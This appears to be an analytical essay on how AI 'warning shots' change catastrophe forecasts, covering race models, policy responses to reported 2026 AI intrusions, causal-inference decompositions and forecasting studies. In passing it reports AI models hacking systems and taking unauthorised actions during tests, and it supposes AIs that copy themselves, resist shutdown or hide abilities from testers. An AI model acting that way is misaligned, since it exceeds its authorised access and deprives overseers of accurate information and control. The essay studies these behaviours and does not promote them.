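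The effect of a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but are more willing to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. A false alarm does not necessarily make people complacent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study that found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina.

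The 2026 intrusions could be seen as either a success or a near miss. Gemini and one of Anthropic's models stopped on their own, but Anthropic's reruns suggested that its model may have stopped only by chance. Reruns like these can show that an apparent success was a near miss, so an investigation affects the response as well as the evidence. A company that publishes only the reassuring outcome may leave people feeling safer than they did before the incident.

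### Responses that raise the risk

A shock can also make people speed up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States understood what had happened and quickly joined a race. Within a year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put billions of dollars into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

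*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why fear of AI might not slow developers down. In its model, each developer compares what it gains by being first with what it gains by being second. A disaster would hurt it equally in both cases, so the harm cancels out, and a warning shot that makes everyone more afraid gives no developer a new reason to wait.

The cancellation fails if a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it believes its own system has a 10% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance, then the worse it expects a disaster to be, the more it wants to win the race. Anthropic has long given a version of this belief as a reason for building advanced AI. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause. However,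 the model treats developers only as players in a winner-takes-all race, while real executives may also care about their reputation, their staff and the law.

Some responses fix only the surface problem. After the 2026 intrusions, the obvious fix was to disconnect test exercises from the internet, but that would not have made the models less reckless. Some fixes could even remove the warning without reducing the danger, as when developers train a model to stop showing a worrying behaviour in tests without changing what causes it.

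Bensinger listed several other ways a response could backfire. Strict rules might slow the most careful developers while reckless ones carry on elsewhere. Frightened people might settle on a bad policy that is hard to undo, or a clumsy law might turn AI researchers against the subject of safety. A warning shot could also persuade investors and generals that AI is more powerful than they had thought. The harm can also create demand for more AI, since AI is useful for stopping AI-assisted cyberattacks and for developing medicines during a pandemic.

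### Optimists and doubters

Even after the intrusions, writers disagree about how people would respond to a warning shot. The 2026 LessWrong essay that gave the example of an overwhelming pandemic also considered military uses of AI and attacks on power and water supplies. It concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, because people may get used to each small step or direct their anger at a foreign enemy instead of at the technology. Elmore is somewhat less pessimistic and thinks the response will be proportional to the work campaigners have done beforehand to explain what such an event would mean.

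Optimists in 2026 point to how quickly concern about AI has grown since the start of the year. They think an event like the Hugging Face intrusion can draw attention to the danger without killing anyone. They also question the comparison with earlier disasters. Most politicians could wait for one before regulating an industry because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, which suggests leaders can act on an argument when they believe the threat is real.

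How much a warning shot changes the risk depends mainly on whether politicians have failed to act because they don't understand the danger or because they have other reasons to press ahead with AI. A warning shot can do a lot to correct ignorance, but much less to change a belief that a rival country will win if theirs stops. Preparing proposals in advance helps in both cases, since frightened politicians tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready.

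### What followed the intrusions of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

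The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

In December the companies agreed to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the 31st. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then too. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

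Congress has moved more slowly. As of 4 December, it had passed none of the three major proposals before it to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, which is the sort of change in rewards needed in the race model. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the present pace of AI development.

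Countries have made less progress on working together. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

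Some of this would have happened anyway, so crediting the intrusions with all of it would overstate their effect. The US government was already moving towards voluntary oversight. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had signed an order, weeks before the July disclosures, setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Voluntary measures go back further, to at least 2023, when seven leading AI companies made safety commitments and eight more followed, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

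The clause on unintended hacking is the easiest part of the accord to trace to the intrusions, since several signatories had just disclosed such hacking. The intrusions probably also affected the timing, and Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. It is harder to say whether the companies would have accepted outside auditors if the intrusions hadn't happened. A forecaster has to imagine the United States of 2026 without the intrusions, including the laws and pledges it would still have produced, and attribute only the difference to the intrusions.

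That difference is in the measures taken, and its effect on the risk is a separate question. An auditor with access to training records might catch another model like Mythos 5 before its release. But the accord could do no good, or even some harm, if the auditors see little or if it persuades Congress that a law is unnecessary. Some measures are also secret, which makes them harder to judge. In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write good laws (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

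### A response is also evidence

A strong response is more likely when things look bad, so it can be evidence that alignment is going badly even while it reduces the risk. Someone who compares warning shots that led to strict laws with those that did not might therefore find more catastrophes after the strict laws, even if every law reduced the risk.

A government's response to a warning shot is evidence about how hard alignment is, because the response depends partly on what investigators find. If alignment is hard, they are more likely to find something alarming when they look closely. Suppose that strict laws follow half of the warning shots in hard worlds but only a quarter of those in easy worlds. The forecaster in the running example, who was at 66.7% for "hard" after the warning shot, should then go up to 80% if strict laws pass and down to about 57% if they don't.

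That update is right only for a forecaster who has not seen the investigators' findings. Once the forecaster has read them, the laws add little evidence, because the lawmakers were reacting to the same information. A response is most informative when the people responding know something that outsiders do not. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Executives who give up something valuable for safety may have seen worrying results inside the company. The delay was a limited sacrifice, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

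A response is also evidence about the people who make it. A weak response to one warning shot should lower expectations of the response to the next, which was the central point of Soares's argument from COVID-19. But it provides little evidence about alignment, so a forecaster who becomes more worried after a weak response should state whether the reason is the technology or the politicians.

### The 40% cut in the running example

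The running example assumes that the response to a warning shot cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40%, whether alignment is hard or easy. The forecaster multiplies the risk without a response by 0.6, so a risk of 10% would become 6%.

The 40% cut in risk is an average over good and bad responses. It could come from a 50% chance of a response that removes 90% of the risk, a 30% chance of one that changes nothing and a 20% chance of one that raises the risk by 25%. Nobody has measured the true figure. Lifland's numbers imply a cut of less than 1%, and Bensinger thought a major effect was more likely to be harmful than helpful. A 40% cut is optimistic by comparison, which makes the example a useful test of whether a warning shot can raise a catastrophe estimate even when people respond well.

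The example also simplifies by using the same cut for both levels of difficulty. Larsen thought the success of a response would depend mainly on how hard alignment is, which suggests a smaller cut in hard worlds. But if alignment is easy, developers may solve it without any warning, so a response may help less there too. The example also assumes the response is equally likely in both kinds of world, so the forecaster learns nothing further about alignment from seeing it. Under these assumptions, the response reduces the total risk but does not change the share that comes from hard worlds.

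## How one conditional probability mixes the two effects

P(C|W), the probability of catastrophe given a warning shot, depends both on what the shot reveals about alignment and on how people respond to it. In the running example, the risk of catastrophe without a response is 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. The response to a warning shot cuts both risks by 40%, to 30% and 3%.

### Seeing a warning shot and bringing one about

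A forecaster can condition on a warning shot in two ways. Observational conditioning means estimating the probability of catastrophe given that people see a warning shot occur, written P(C|W). Interventional conditioning means estimating the probability of catastrophe if someone caused a warning shot from outside, written P(C|do(W)). The computer scientist Judea Pearl used this notation, called the do-operator, in a 1995 paper. In medicine, as Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, the notation stands for the probability of an outcome if everyone in the population had to have the same treatment.

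*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses ice cream sales as an example of the difference between observing something and intervening on it. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so anyone who sees high sales should expect more crime. But closing all the ice cream shops would not reduce crime. On a causal diagram, intervening on something means deleting every arrow that points into it and leaving the other arrows alone. Once the shops are closed, the weather no longer affects sales, so low sales are no longer a sign of cool weather.

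In the diagram for warning shots, the only arrow into the warning shot comes from alignment difficulty. If someone brings about a warning shot regardless of how hard alignment is, the event is no longer evidence about alignment, and the probability of "hard" stays where it started. The arrows that lead from the warning shot to catastrophe are still there, so at each level of difficulty the risk after a shot is the same as before. If d is the level of difficulty and Σ means adding up over "hard" and "easy", the two probabilities are:

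P(C|W) = Σ P(C|d,W) × P(d|W)

P(C|do(W)) = Σ P(C|d,W) × P(d)

P(C|W) and P(C|do(W)) are averages of the same two risks, 30% and 3%, with different weights. P(C|W) weights them by how likely each difficulty is after a warning shot, and P(C|do(W)) by how likely each was beforehand. Pearl and his co-authors call the formula for P(C|do(W)) the adjustment formula.

The formula gives the right answer only if warning shots and catastrophe have no common cause besides difficulty. Rapid progress in AI's abilities could be one, since it might make both more likely. A forecaster who adjusted only for difficulty would then attribute some of the danger from rapid progress to the response, and would underestimate how useful the response is. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers and the researchers don't know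 this. Transplants will then look better than they are, even if the researchers compare only patients who are equally ill.

A forecaster can also adjust for too much. A warning shot affects the later risk only through the response, so a forecaster who holds the response fixed will find that warning shots have no causal effect.

### Completing the example

In 1,000 possible worlds, the forecaster expects these numbers of catastrophes:

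| Kind of world | Number of worlds | Risk in each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, warning shot | 240 | 30% | 72 |
| Easy, warning shot | 120 | 3% | 3.6 |
| Hard, no warning shot | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| Easy, no warning shot | 480 | 5% | 24 |

A warning shot happens in 360 of these worlds, and 75.6 of those end in catastrophe, so P(C|W) is 21%. Of the 640 worlds without one, 104 end in catastrophe, so P(C|no W) is 16.25%. The catastrophe estimate is therefore 4.75 percentage points higher with a warning shot than without one.

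For interventional conditioning, the forecaster imagines a warning shot in all 1,000 worlds. The risk is then 30% in the 400 hard worlds and 3% in the 600 easy ones, which gives 138 catastrophes, or 13.8%. If someone instead prevented every warning shot, the risks would be 50% and 5%, which gives 230 catastrophes, or 23%. Causing a warning shot therefore lowers the risk by 9.2 points compared with preventing it, even though seeing one raises the estimate.

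Before knowing whether a warning shot will happen, the forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at about 18% (179.6 of the 1,000 worlds). Suppose an official sees only that the risk is 21% with a warning shot and 16.25% without one, concludes that warning shots are dangerous, and hides them all from the public. The official would expect the risk to fall from 18% to 16.25%, but it would rise to 23%, because the hard worlds would still be hard and nobody would respond.

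### Splitting the difference

To separate the two effects, the forecaster can imagine a world in which a warning shot has happened but nobody responds. In that world, the probability that alignment is hard is 66.7%, and the risks are still 50% and 5%, so the overall risk is 35%. This splits the difference between P(C|no W) and P(C|W) into two steps. The risk first rises from 16.25% to 35%, which is the evidential effect because only the forecaster's beliefs about alignment have changed. Adding only the response then lowers the risk to 21%, which is the causal effect.

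In symbols, the forecaster adds the imagined 35% to the difference and subtracts it again, which gives:

P(C|W) − P(C|no W) = evidential term + causal term

evidential term = Σ P(C|d,no W) × [P(d|W) − P(d|no W)]

causal term = Σ [P(C|d,W) − P(C|d,no W)] × P(d|W)

The evidential term is +18.75 points and the causal term is −14 points, which add up to the 4.75-point rise. A small rise in the estimate can therefore result from two large effects that mostly cancel.

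Economists have long used the same split. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, introduces it by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 US survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. Taken at face value, this would mean that hospitals make people sicker, but people who go to hospital are usually less healthy to begin with. The chapter splits the observed difference like this:

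observed difference = average effect on the treated + selection bias

The average effect on the treated is how much hospital care changed the health of the people who received it. Selection bias is how much their health would have differed from everyone else's without hospital care. In the running example, the "treated" are the worlds with a warning shot. The causal term is the drop in their risk from 35% to 21% due to the response. The evidential term is the difference between the 35% risk they would have had without a response and the 16.25% risk in the other worlds.

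Economists call this a bias because they usually want to know only what the treatment does, but a forecaster predicting the outcome should not correct for it.

### How good the response has to be

With a better response, P(C|W) would be lower than P(C|no W), which is 16.25%. The risk after a warning shot is 35% before counting the response, so the response would have to remove more than 53.6% of that risk. The table gives the results for responses of different strengths.

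| Cut in risk from the response | Estimate after seeing a warning shot | Compared with seeing none | Effect of bringing one about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | +18.75 points | 0 |
| 20% | 28% | +11.75 points | −4.6 points |
| 40% | 21% | +4.75 points | −9.2 points |
| 53.6% | 16.25% | 0 | −12.3 points |
| 80% | 7% | −9.25 points | −18.4 points |

Causing a warning shot reduces the risk in every row except the top one. But as long as the response cuts the risk by less than 53.6%, a forecaster who sees a warning shot should still be more worried than one who sees none. The estimate can therefore be higher after a warning shot whether the response is useless or removes half of the risk.

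At a cut of exactly 53.6%, causing a warning shot would lower the risk from 23% to 10.7%, but the forecaster would give the same estimate with or without one. Someone who saw only those two matching estimates might wrongly conclude that warning shots don't matter.

The more strongly a warning shot indicates that alignment is hard, the more risk the response has to remove to bring the estimate below what it would be without a warning shot. Suppose the chance of a warning shot stays at 20% in easy worlds but is only 40% in hard ones, so that the likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 3. The response then has to remove only about 35% of the risk. If the chance in hard worlds is 80%, the ratio is 4 and the response has to remove about 70%.

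### The order of the two steps

The split into +18.75 and −14 points comes from updating the beliefs first and adding the response second. The forecaster could equally well add the response first. In the worlds without a warning shot, alignment is hard with a probability of 25%, and adding the response lowers the risk from 16.25% to 9.75%. Updating the beliefs then raises it to 21%. In this order, the causal term is −6.5 points and the evidential term is +11.25. They still add up to 4.75, but both are much smaller in magnitude.

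Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, prove that the difference can also be split another way. Their causal term, the effect of the intervention itself, is −9.2 points here. The remaining +13.95 points come from comparing the probability of catastrophe when a forecaster sees each outcome with the probability if someone brought that outcome about. P(C|W) is 7.2 points higher than P(C|do(W)), and P(C|no W) is 6.75 points lower than P(C|do(no W)), which together make 13.95 points.

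The three causal terms differ because the response removes 40% of whatever risk is there, and there is more risk to remove when alignment is more likely to be hard. Each of them answers a different practical question:

- Someone who has seen a warning shot and wants to know how much the response to it matters should use −14 points.
- Someone choosing in advance between making sure that a warning shot happens and making sure that none does should use −9.2.
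- Someone who knows that no warning shot happened, and wonders what difference one would have made, should use −6.5.

The 9.2 figure is the average of the other two, weighted by the 36% of worlds that have a warning shot and the 64% that don't. Bringing about a warning shot has a smaller benefit when compared with leaving it to chance, because some worlds would have had one anyway. In that comparison, the risk falls only from about 18% to 13.8%.

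Statisticians call this difficulty the index number problem. It arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method for explaining differences between two groups, such as the pay gap between men and women. The method divides the difference into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics affect the outcome. The size of each part depends on which group serves as the reference. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the choice of reference group could change a study's conclusions as well as its numbers.

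Quintero and colleagues used records of intensive-care patients to explain the difference between men's and women's death rates, and repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With ordinary linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part of the difference in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a much more complex machine-learning model, this happened in 76. Only 2 of the reversals with linear regression and 19 of those with TabPFN were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been noise. But the researchers also showed mathematically that reversals are not just a product of small samples or badly chosen models.

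No such reversal can happen in the running example, because the response cuts the risk by the same proportion in hard and easy worlds. It can happen if the response helps in one kind of world and does harm in the other. Suppose a hasty response lowers the risk from 50% to 40% if alignment is hard, but raises it from 5% to 10% if alignment is easy, perhaps because clumsy rules hold back developers who were about to solve the problem. The causal term is then −5 points if we update the beliefs first and +1.25 points if we add the response first. Both are correct, because this response lowers the risk on average in the worlds that have warning shots and would raise it on average in the worlds that don't.

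Averaging the two orders would hide this disagreement. Quintero and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report results for both reference groups. For warning shots, researchers can often do better by choosing the figure that fits the decision.

Expressing the effects as ratios removes the problem in the running example. The evidence multiplies the risk by about 2.15 and the response multiplies it by 0.6, whichever comes first. This works only because the response cuts the risk by the same proportion at both levels of difficulty. With the hasty response, the ratios also depend on the order.

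### Different beliefs behind the same numbers

Suppose a forecaster reports only three numbers: a 36% chance of a warning shot, a 21% risk of catastrophe if the warning shot happens, and a 16.25% risk if it doesn't. These numbers come from the running example, but people with very different beliefs could report the same ones.

One such person expects no response and thinks that warning shots reveal fairly little. They start with a 28.8% probability that alignment is hard, which would rise to 35.6% after a warning shot and fall to 25% without one. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it isn't, their overall risk is exactly 21% after a warning shot and 16.25% without one. Another person thinks that warning shots reveal nothing about alignment, and that people respond so badly that they raise the risk by 29%. The table compares the three.

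| | Helpful response (running example) | No response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" at the start | 40% | 28.8% | 25% |
| "Hard" after a warning shot | 66.7% | 35.6% | 25% |
| "Hard" after no warning shot | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Effect of the response on the risk | 40% lower | None | 29% higher |
| Estimate after a warning shot | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Estimate after no warning shot | 16.25% | 16.25% | 16.25% |
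| Effect of bringing one about | −9.2 points | 0 | +4.75 points |

All three would also give the same overall catastrophe estimate, about 18%. But if legislators asked them whether companies should have to publish more incidents, the forecaster who expects a helpful response would support it, the one who expects no response would think it made no difference, and the one who expects a harmful response would oppose it.

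*Causal Inference* calls an effect nonidentifiable when the observed data are compatible with several values of it. The three reported numbers are compatible with a warning shot that helps, does nothing or does harm, so they cannot identify its effect. More precise answers or more respondents would not help. Pearl points out that statistics on symptoms and diseases cannot show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. A researcher has to add an assumption about what causes what, and a larger sample does not reduce the error from a wrong assumption.

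In this case, we could distinguish the three forecasters if each also reported how likely alignment is to be hard after a warning shot. Their answers would be 66.7%, 35.6% and 25%. This works only because all three agree that the risk without a response is 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. Forecasters who also disagreed about those figures would have to report more numbers.

### What it could mean to bring about a warning shot

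The do-operator describes an ideal intervention, which makes the warning shot happen and changes other things only through it. In practice, someone would have to bring one about in a particular way. Researchers could stage an event, an investigator could happen to find an incident that nobody had noticed, or a company could publicise one that it already knew about. These actions have different effects even when the response always cuts the risk by 40%.

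A staged event comes closest to the ideal intervention, because people can stage it whether alignment is hard or easy. If everyone responds as they would to a real warning shot, the risk is 13.8%, compared with 23% if there is no warning shot in any world. But people respond to a warning shot largely because they think it reveals something, and they may respond less to an event that would have happened however hard alignment is. If they know it was staged and their response cuts the risk by only 10%, the risk falls from 23% to 20.7%. If they later find out they were deceived, they may ignore the next real warning, and the risk could rise.

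Some events that researchers arrange are not staged in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access but did not choose what the model did with it, so the model's unauthorised actions were still evidence about alignment. An honest demonstration of this kind can persuade people for good reasons, but nobody can guarantee the result, because a well-aligned model might do nothing wrong.

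Suppose that all warning shots in the example begin as hidden incidents, and that an investigator who looks for them will find and publish every one. If nobody looks, nobody responds, and the risk is 23%. If the investigator looks, the risk is about 18%, since there is a 36% chance of finding an incident that prompts a response. Looking lowers the risk by about 5 points, a little over half as much as a convincing staged event would, because the investigator can only find an incident if one has happened.

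A company deciding whether to publicise an incident already knows that it happened, so its probability that alignment is hard is 66.7%. The risk is 35% if the company keeps quiet and 21% if it publishes, so publishing lowers the risk by 14 percentage points. The 16.25% figure is irrelevant to this decision because it applies only to worlds without an incident.

Preventing a warning shot is just as ambiguous. The 23% figure applies if someone hides all incidents or prevents them without making alignment any easier. If developers prevent incidents by learning how to align their models, they have made alignment easier, and the risk could be far below 23%.

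Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the general problem with an invented example about cholesterol. One kind, LDL, causes heart disease, and another, HDL, helps to prevent it. Total cholesterol is medium if either kind is high and the other is low. A diet that brings a patient's total to medium could therefore leave the patient with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on which kind is high, so setting the total to medium has no single effect. They think it is reasonable to report the whole range, to weight the possibilities by how likely they are, or to say that nobody can tell. Researchers who ran a randomised trial without knowing about the two kinds would report just one of the figures, which would be misleading.

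Epidemiologists have argued over whether such questions make sense. Hernán and Taubman claimed that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined in studies that only observe people's weight. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, they reasoned that losing weight through exercise may affect mortality differently from losing it through liposuction, so a claim about the effect of weight means little unless it specifies the method.

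Pearl (2018) disagrees in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, arguing that the do-operator refers to a minimal change in obesity itself, regardless of how anyone achieves it. He notes that no available policy can simply stop people from smoking, but researchers still want to know how smoking affects cancer because the answer helps them judge every policy that might reduce smoking. By the same reasoning, it is worth knowing how a warning shot affects the risk even if nobody can produce one without changing anything else. If warning shots did not affect the risk, for example, there would be no point in looking for better ways to publicise them.

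Pearl's argument works less well for warning shots in general than for one specific event. He treats obesity as a specific set of factors, whether or not anyone can measure them all. He also accepts that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of effects rather than a single effect. "Bring about a warning shot" is similarly ambiguous because it could mean a break-in during a test, a failed attempt to take over a data centre or an attack that kills hundreds of people. Pearl and his opponents would probably agree that the forecaster should specify the event, who learns of it and what they believe about its origin.

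If a forecaster asks about warning shots in general, the answer is an average over the different kinds and holds only while their mix stays the same. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) makes this point about breastfeeding. Some mothers who start will stop within three months and others will continue, so the measured effect of starting applies only where a similar proportion continues. An estimate based on the break-ins of 2026, which did little visible harm, would be a poor guide to the effect of an AI-assisted pandemic.

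## What forecasters have answered when asked about warning shots

In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people how a warning shot would change their catastrophe estimates. Most answers were increases. The main exception was among people already worried about AI, slightly more of whom lowered their estimate than raised it after about an hour's thought.

### Sceptics and worriers in 2023

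*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 22 people with very different views of AI in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

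Catastrophe meant that AI caused either human extinction by 2100 or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The initial median estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

The project was looking for events before 2030 that would change these estimates. Two of the candidates were warning shots:

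- In the single version, an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days.
- In the escalating version, AI first kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. Within three years it causes a second disaster, with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

Participants spent about ten minutes on each question and later returned to the escalating one for about an hour. The table gives each group's median catastrophe estimate and the number of people whose estimate would rise, fall or stay the same if the event happened.

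| Question | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Concerned: up / down / same | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: up / down / same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ten minutes | 32% / 22% | 7 / 1 / 0 | 0.25% / 0.1% | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Escalating, ten minutes | 37% / 23.3% | 6 / 2 / 0 | 0.32% / 0.1% | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| Escalating, one hour | 17% / 23.4% | 3 / 4 / 0 | 1.3% / 0.1% | 8 / 2 / 1 |

Nobody was asked for the "if not" figures. Rosenberg and colleagues worked them out from each person's other answers:

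estimate if not = (overall estimate − chance of event × estimate if it happens) ÷ (1 − chance of event)

If someone's overall estimate is 20%, and they give an event a 35% chance and would raise their estimate to 28% if it happened, then to be consistent they must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. When the event is unlikely, this "if not" figure stays close to the overall estimate. The median concerned participant gave escalating warning shots only a 5% chance in the hour-long round, so the "if not" figures add little to what people said about the event itself.

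The medians also need careful interpretation. In the hour-long round, 17% and 23.4% are both below the concerned group's starting median of 25%. No single forecaster could consistently hold all three numbers, because an overall estimate has to lie between the two conditional ones. The medians can fall this way because they come from different people, and only seven of the 11 concerned participants are in the hour-long figures. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the 17% with a starting figure of 28.4%, but that is the group's mean. The counts of forecasters who raised or lowered their estimates are a safer guide to the direction of change.

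### Two readings of one question

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)". They acknowledge that participants could have given either an all-else-equal forecast, which counts only what the event itself would cause, or an all-things-considered forecast, which also counts what the event implies about the world in which it happens. Judging by what participants wrote, the researchers believe most gave all-things-considered forecasts, so they decline to say whether participants thought any particular event would be good or bad in itself.

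Forecasters who read the question differently could split as they did in the hour-long round, even if they all held the same beliefs about AI. Suppose seven people hold the beliefs in the running example, with an overall estimate of about 18%. Three read the question as all-things-considered and answer 21%, while four read it as all-else-equal and answer 13.8%. The median then falls from 18% to 13.8%. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that the group disagreed about AI.

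The researchers' evidence about how people read the prompt comes largely from another question, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Vincent, would raise his estimated chance of catastrophe to 60% if it did, because AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Another, Stella, would lower hers to 1%. The question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so Stella took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems. Both treated the growth as evidence about the world, so even if everyone gives an all-things-considered forecast, the same event can be evidence of higher risk to some forecasters and lower risk to others.

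### Ten minutes against an hour

The two versions of the escalating question had the same core wording, but the hour-long one included clarifications added on 10 and 16 May. Harm would count only if it could not have happened without major advances in AI, which excluded drone attacks in Ukraine but included a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon. Falls in companies' market value did not count as damage.

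These clarifications could have changed the answers. A terrorist attack reveals much less about alignment than an AI system killing people on its own initiative. Someone who pictured a rogue AI in the ten-minute round and then read about the terrorist would have had a reason to lower their estimate unrelated to the extra time.

The project asked about two other events in both a short and a long form, which helps check whether time made a difference. The figures are medians for the concerned group.

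| Event by 2030 | Ten minutes: if it happens / if not | One hour: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots | 37% / 23.3% | 17% / 23.4% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 20% / 12% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The US adopts at least four (short form) or five (long form) of 12 proposed AI policies | 20% / 22.9% | 18% / 27.8% |

In all three cases, the event looked better relative to its absence after an hour than after ten minutes. Perhaps the bad news in an event is obvious at once, and it takes longer to think through how people would respond. But the individual answers on the testers' finding don't fit this explanation. The share of concerned participants whom the finding would have made more worried rose slightly, from five of eight in the short round to eight of 11 in the long one.

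The two rounds also didn't include all the same people. Of the 11 concerned participants, eight are in the short-round figures for escalating warning shots and seven are in the long-round figures, so as few as four may have answered in both. If the rounds were separate random samples of people whose views had not changed, a difference at least as large as that between six out of eight and three out of seven would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

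### The reasons people gave

FRI later attributed the concerned group's lower estimate in the hour-long round mostly to the possibility that a warning shot would spur people to act. The participants' online debates show how some of them thought about this, though often in connection with other events.

James, a sceptic, compared humanity to an immune system because something bad would prompt people to act. An AI doing something bad would therefore not be enough on its own to raise James's forecast. Riley, from the concerned group, thought the response would be slow. Regulation usually comes years after the first problems, Riley argued, and governments have handled nuclear weapons and climate change poorly. When asked about testers finding dangerous abilities, Riley said the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean shorter timelines, and added, "I don't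 know how it all washes out."

Blake, another sceptic, considered an AI that was told to book a table for dinner and instead tried to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Blake thought a limited incident like this could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm. Real physical harm would worry Blake somewhat more, because it would suggest that the expected safeguards were not working, and harm that continued or escalated would be worse still.

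Blake's last point helps to explain why the sceptics' estimates rose. Sceptics tended to believe that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that escalating warning shots would show that both beliefs were wrong. A second disaster is bad news about the response as well as about AI, because it can happen only if the response to the first did not prevent it. This makes it more striking that four of the seven concerned participants still lowered their estimates. They may have expected the second disaster to prompt an effective response when the first had not.

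An alarming event can also lower a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe. Ume, a concerned participant who put catastrophe at 60%, would have dropped to 3% if testers found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Ume thought that a capable misaligned system would probably hide such abilities in a test, so a system that showed them would most likely be aligned. Most participants concluded the opposite.

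While the project was running, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their overall catastrophe estimates. Three of them did so because of this reaction, going from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Yet concerned participants had often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much. Rosenberg and colleagues consider these answers inconsistent with the lowered estimates, so people may underestimate how much a real response would reassure them.

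### How much could a policy response do?

The answers about policy roughly suggest how large a causal effect the concerned group might have accepted. All 11 members would have been less worried if the US adopted at least five of the 12 proposed policies. They gave this a median chance of 36%, and their median risk estimates were 18% if it happened and 27.8% if it didn't, which implies an overall risk of about 24%. A warning shot that made adoption certain would cut the risk from 24% to 18%, or by about a quarter, which is less than the 40% cut in the running example.

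An enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months seems to have a larger effect. The concerned group's median risk estimates were 9% with a pause and 21.8% without one, and the group gave a pause a 5% chance of happening. By these estimates, making a pause certain would cut the risk by more than half.

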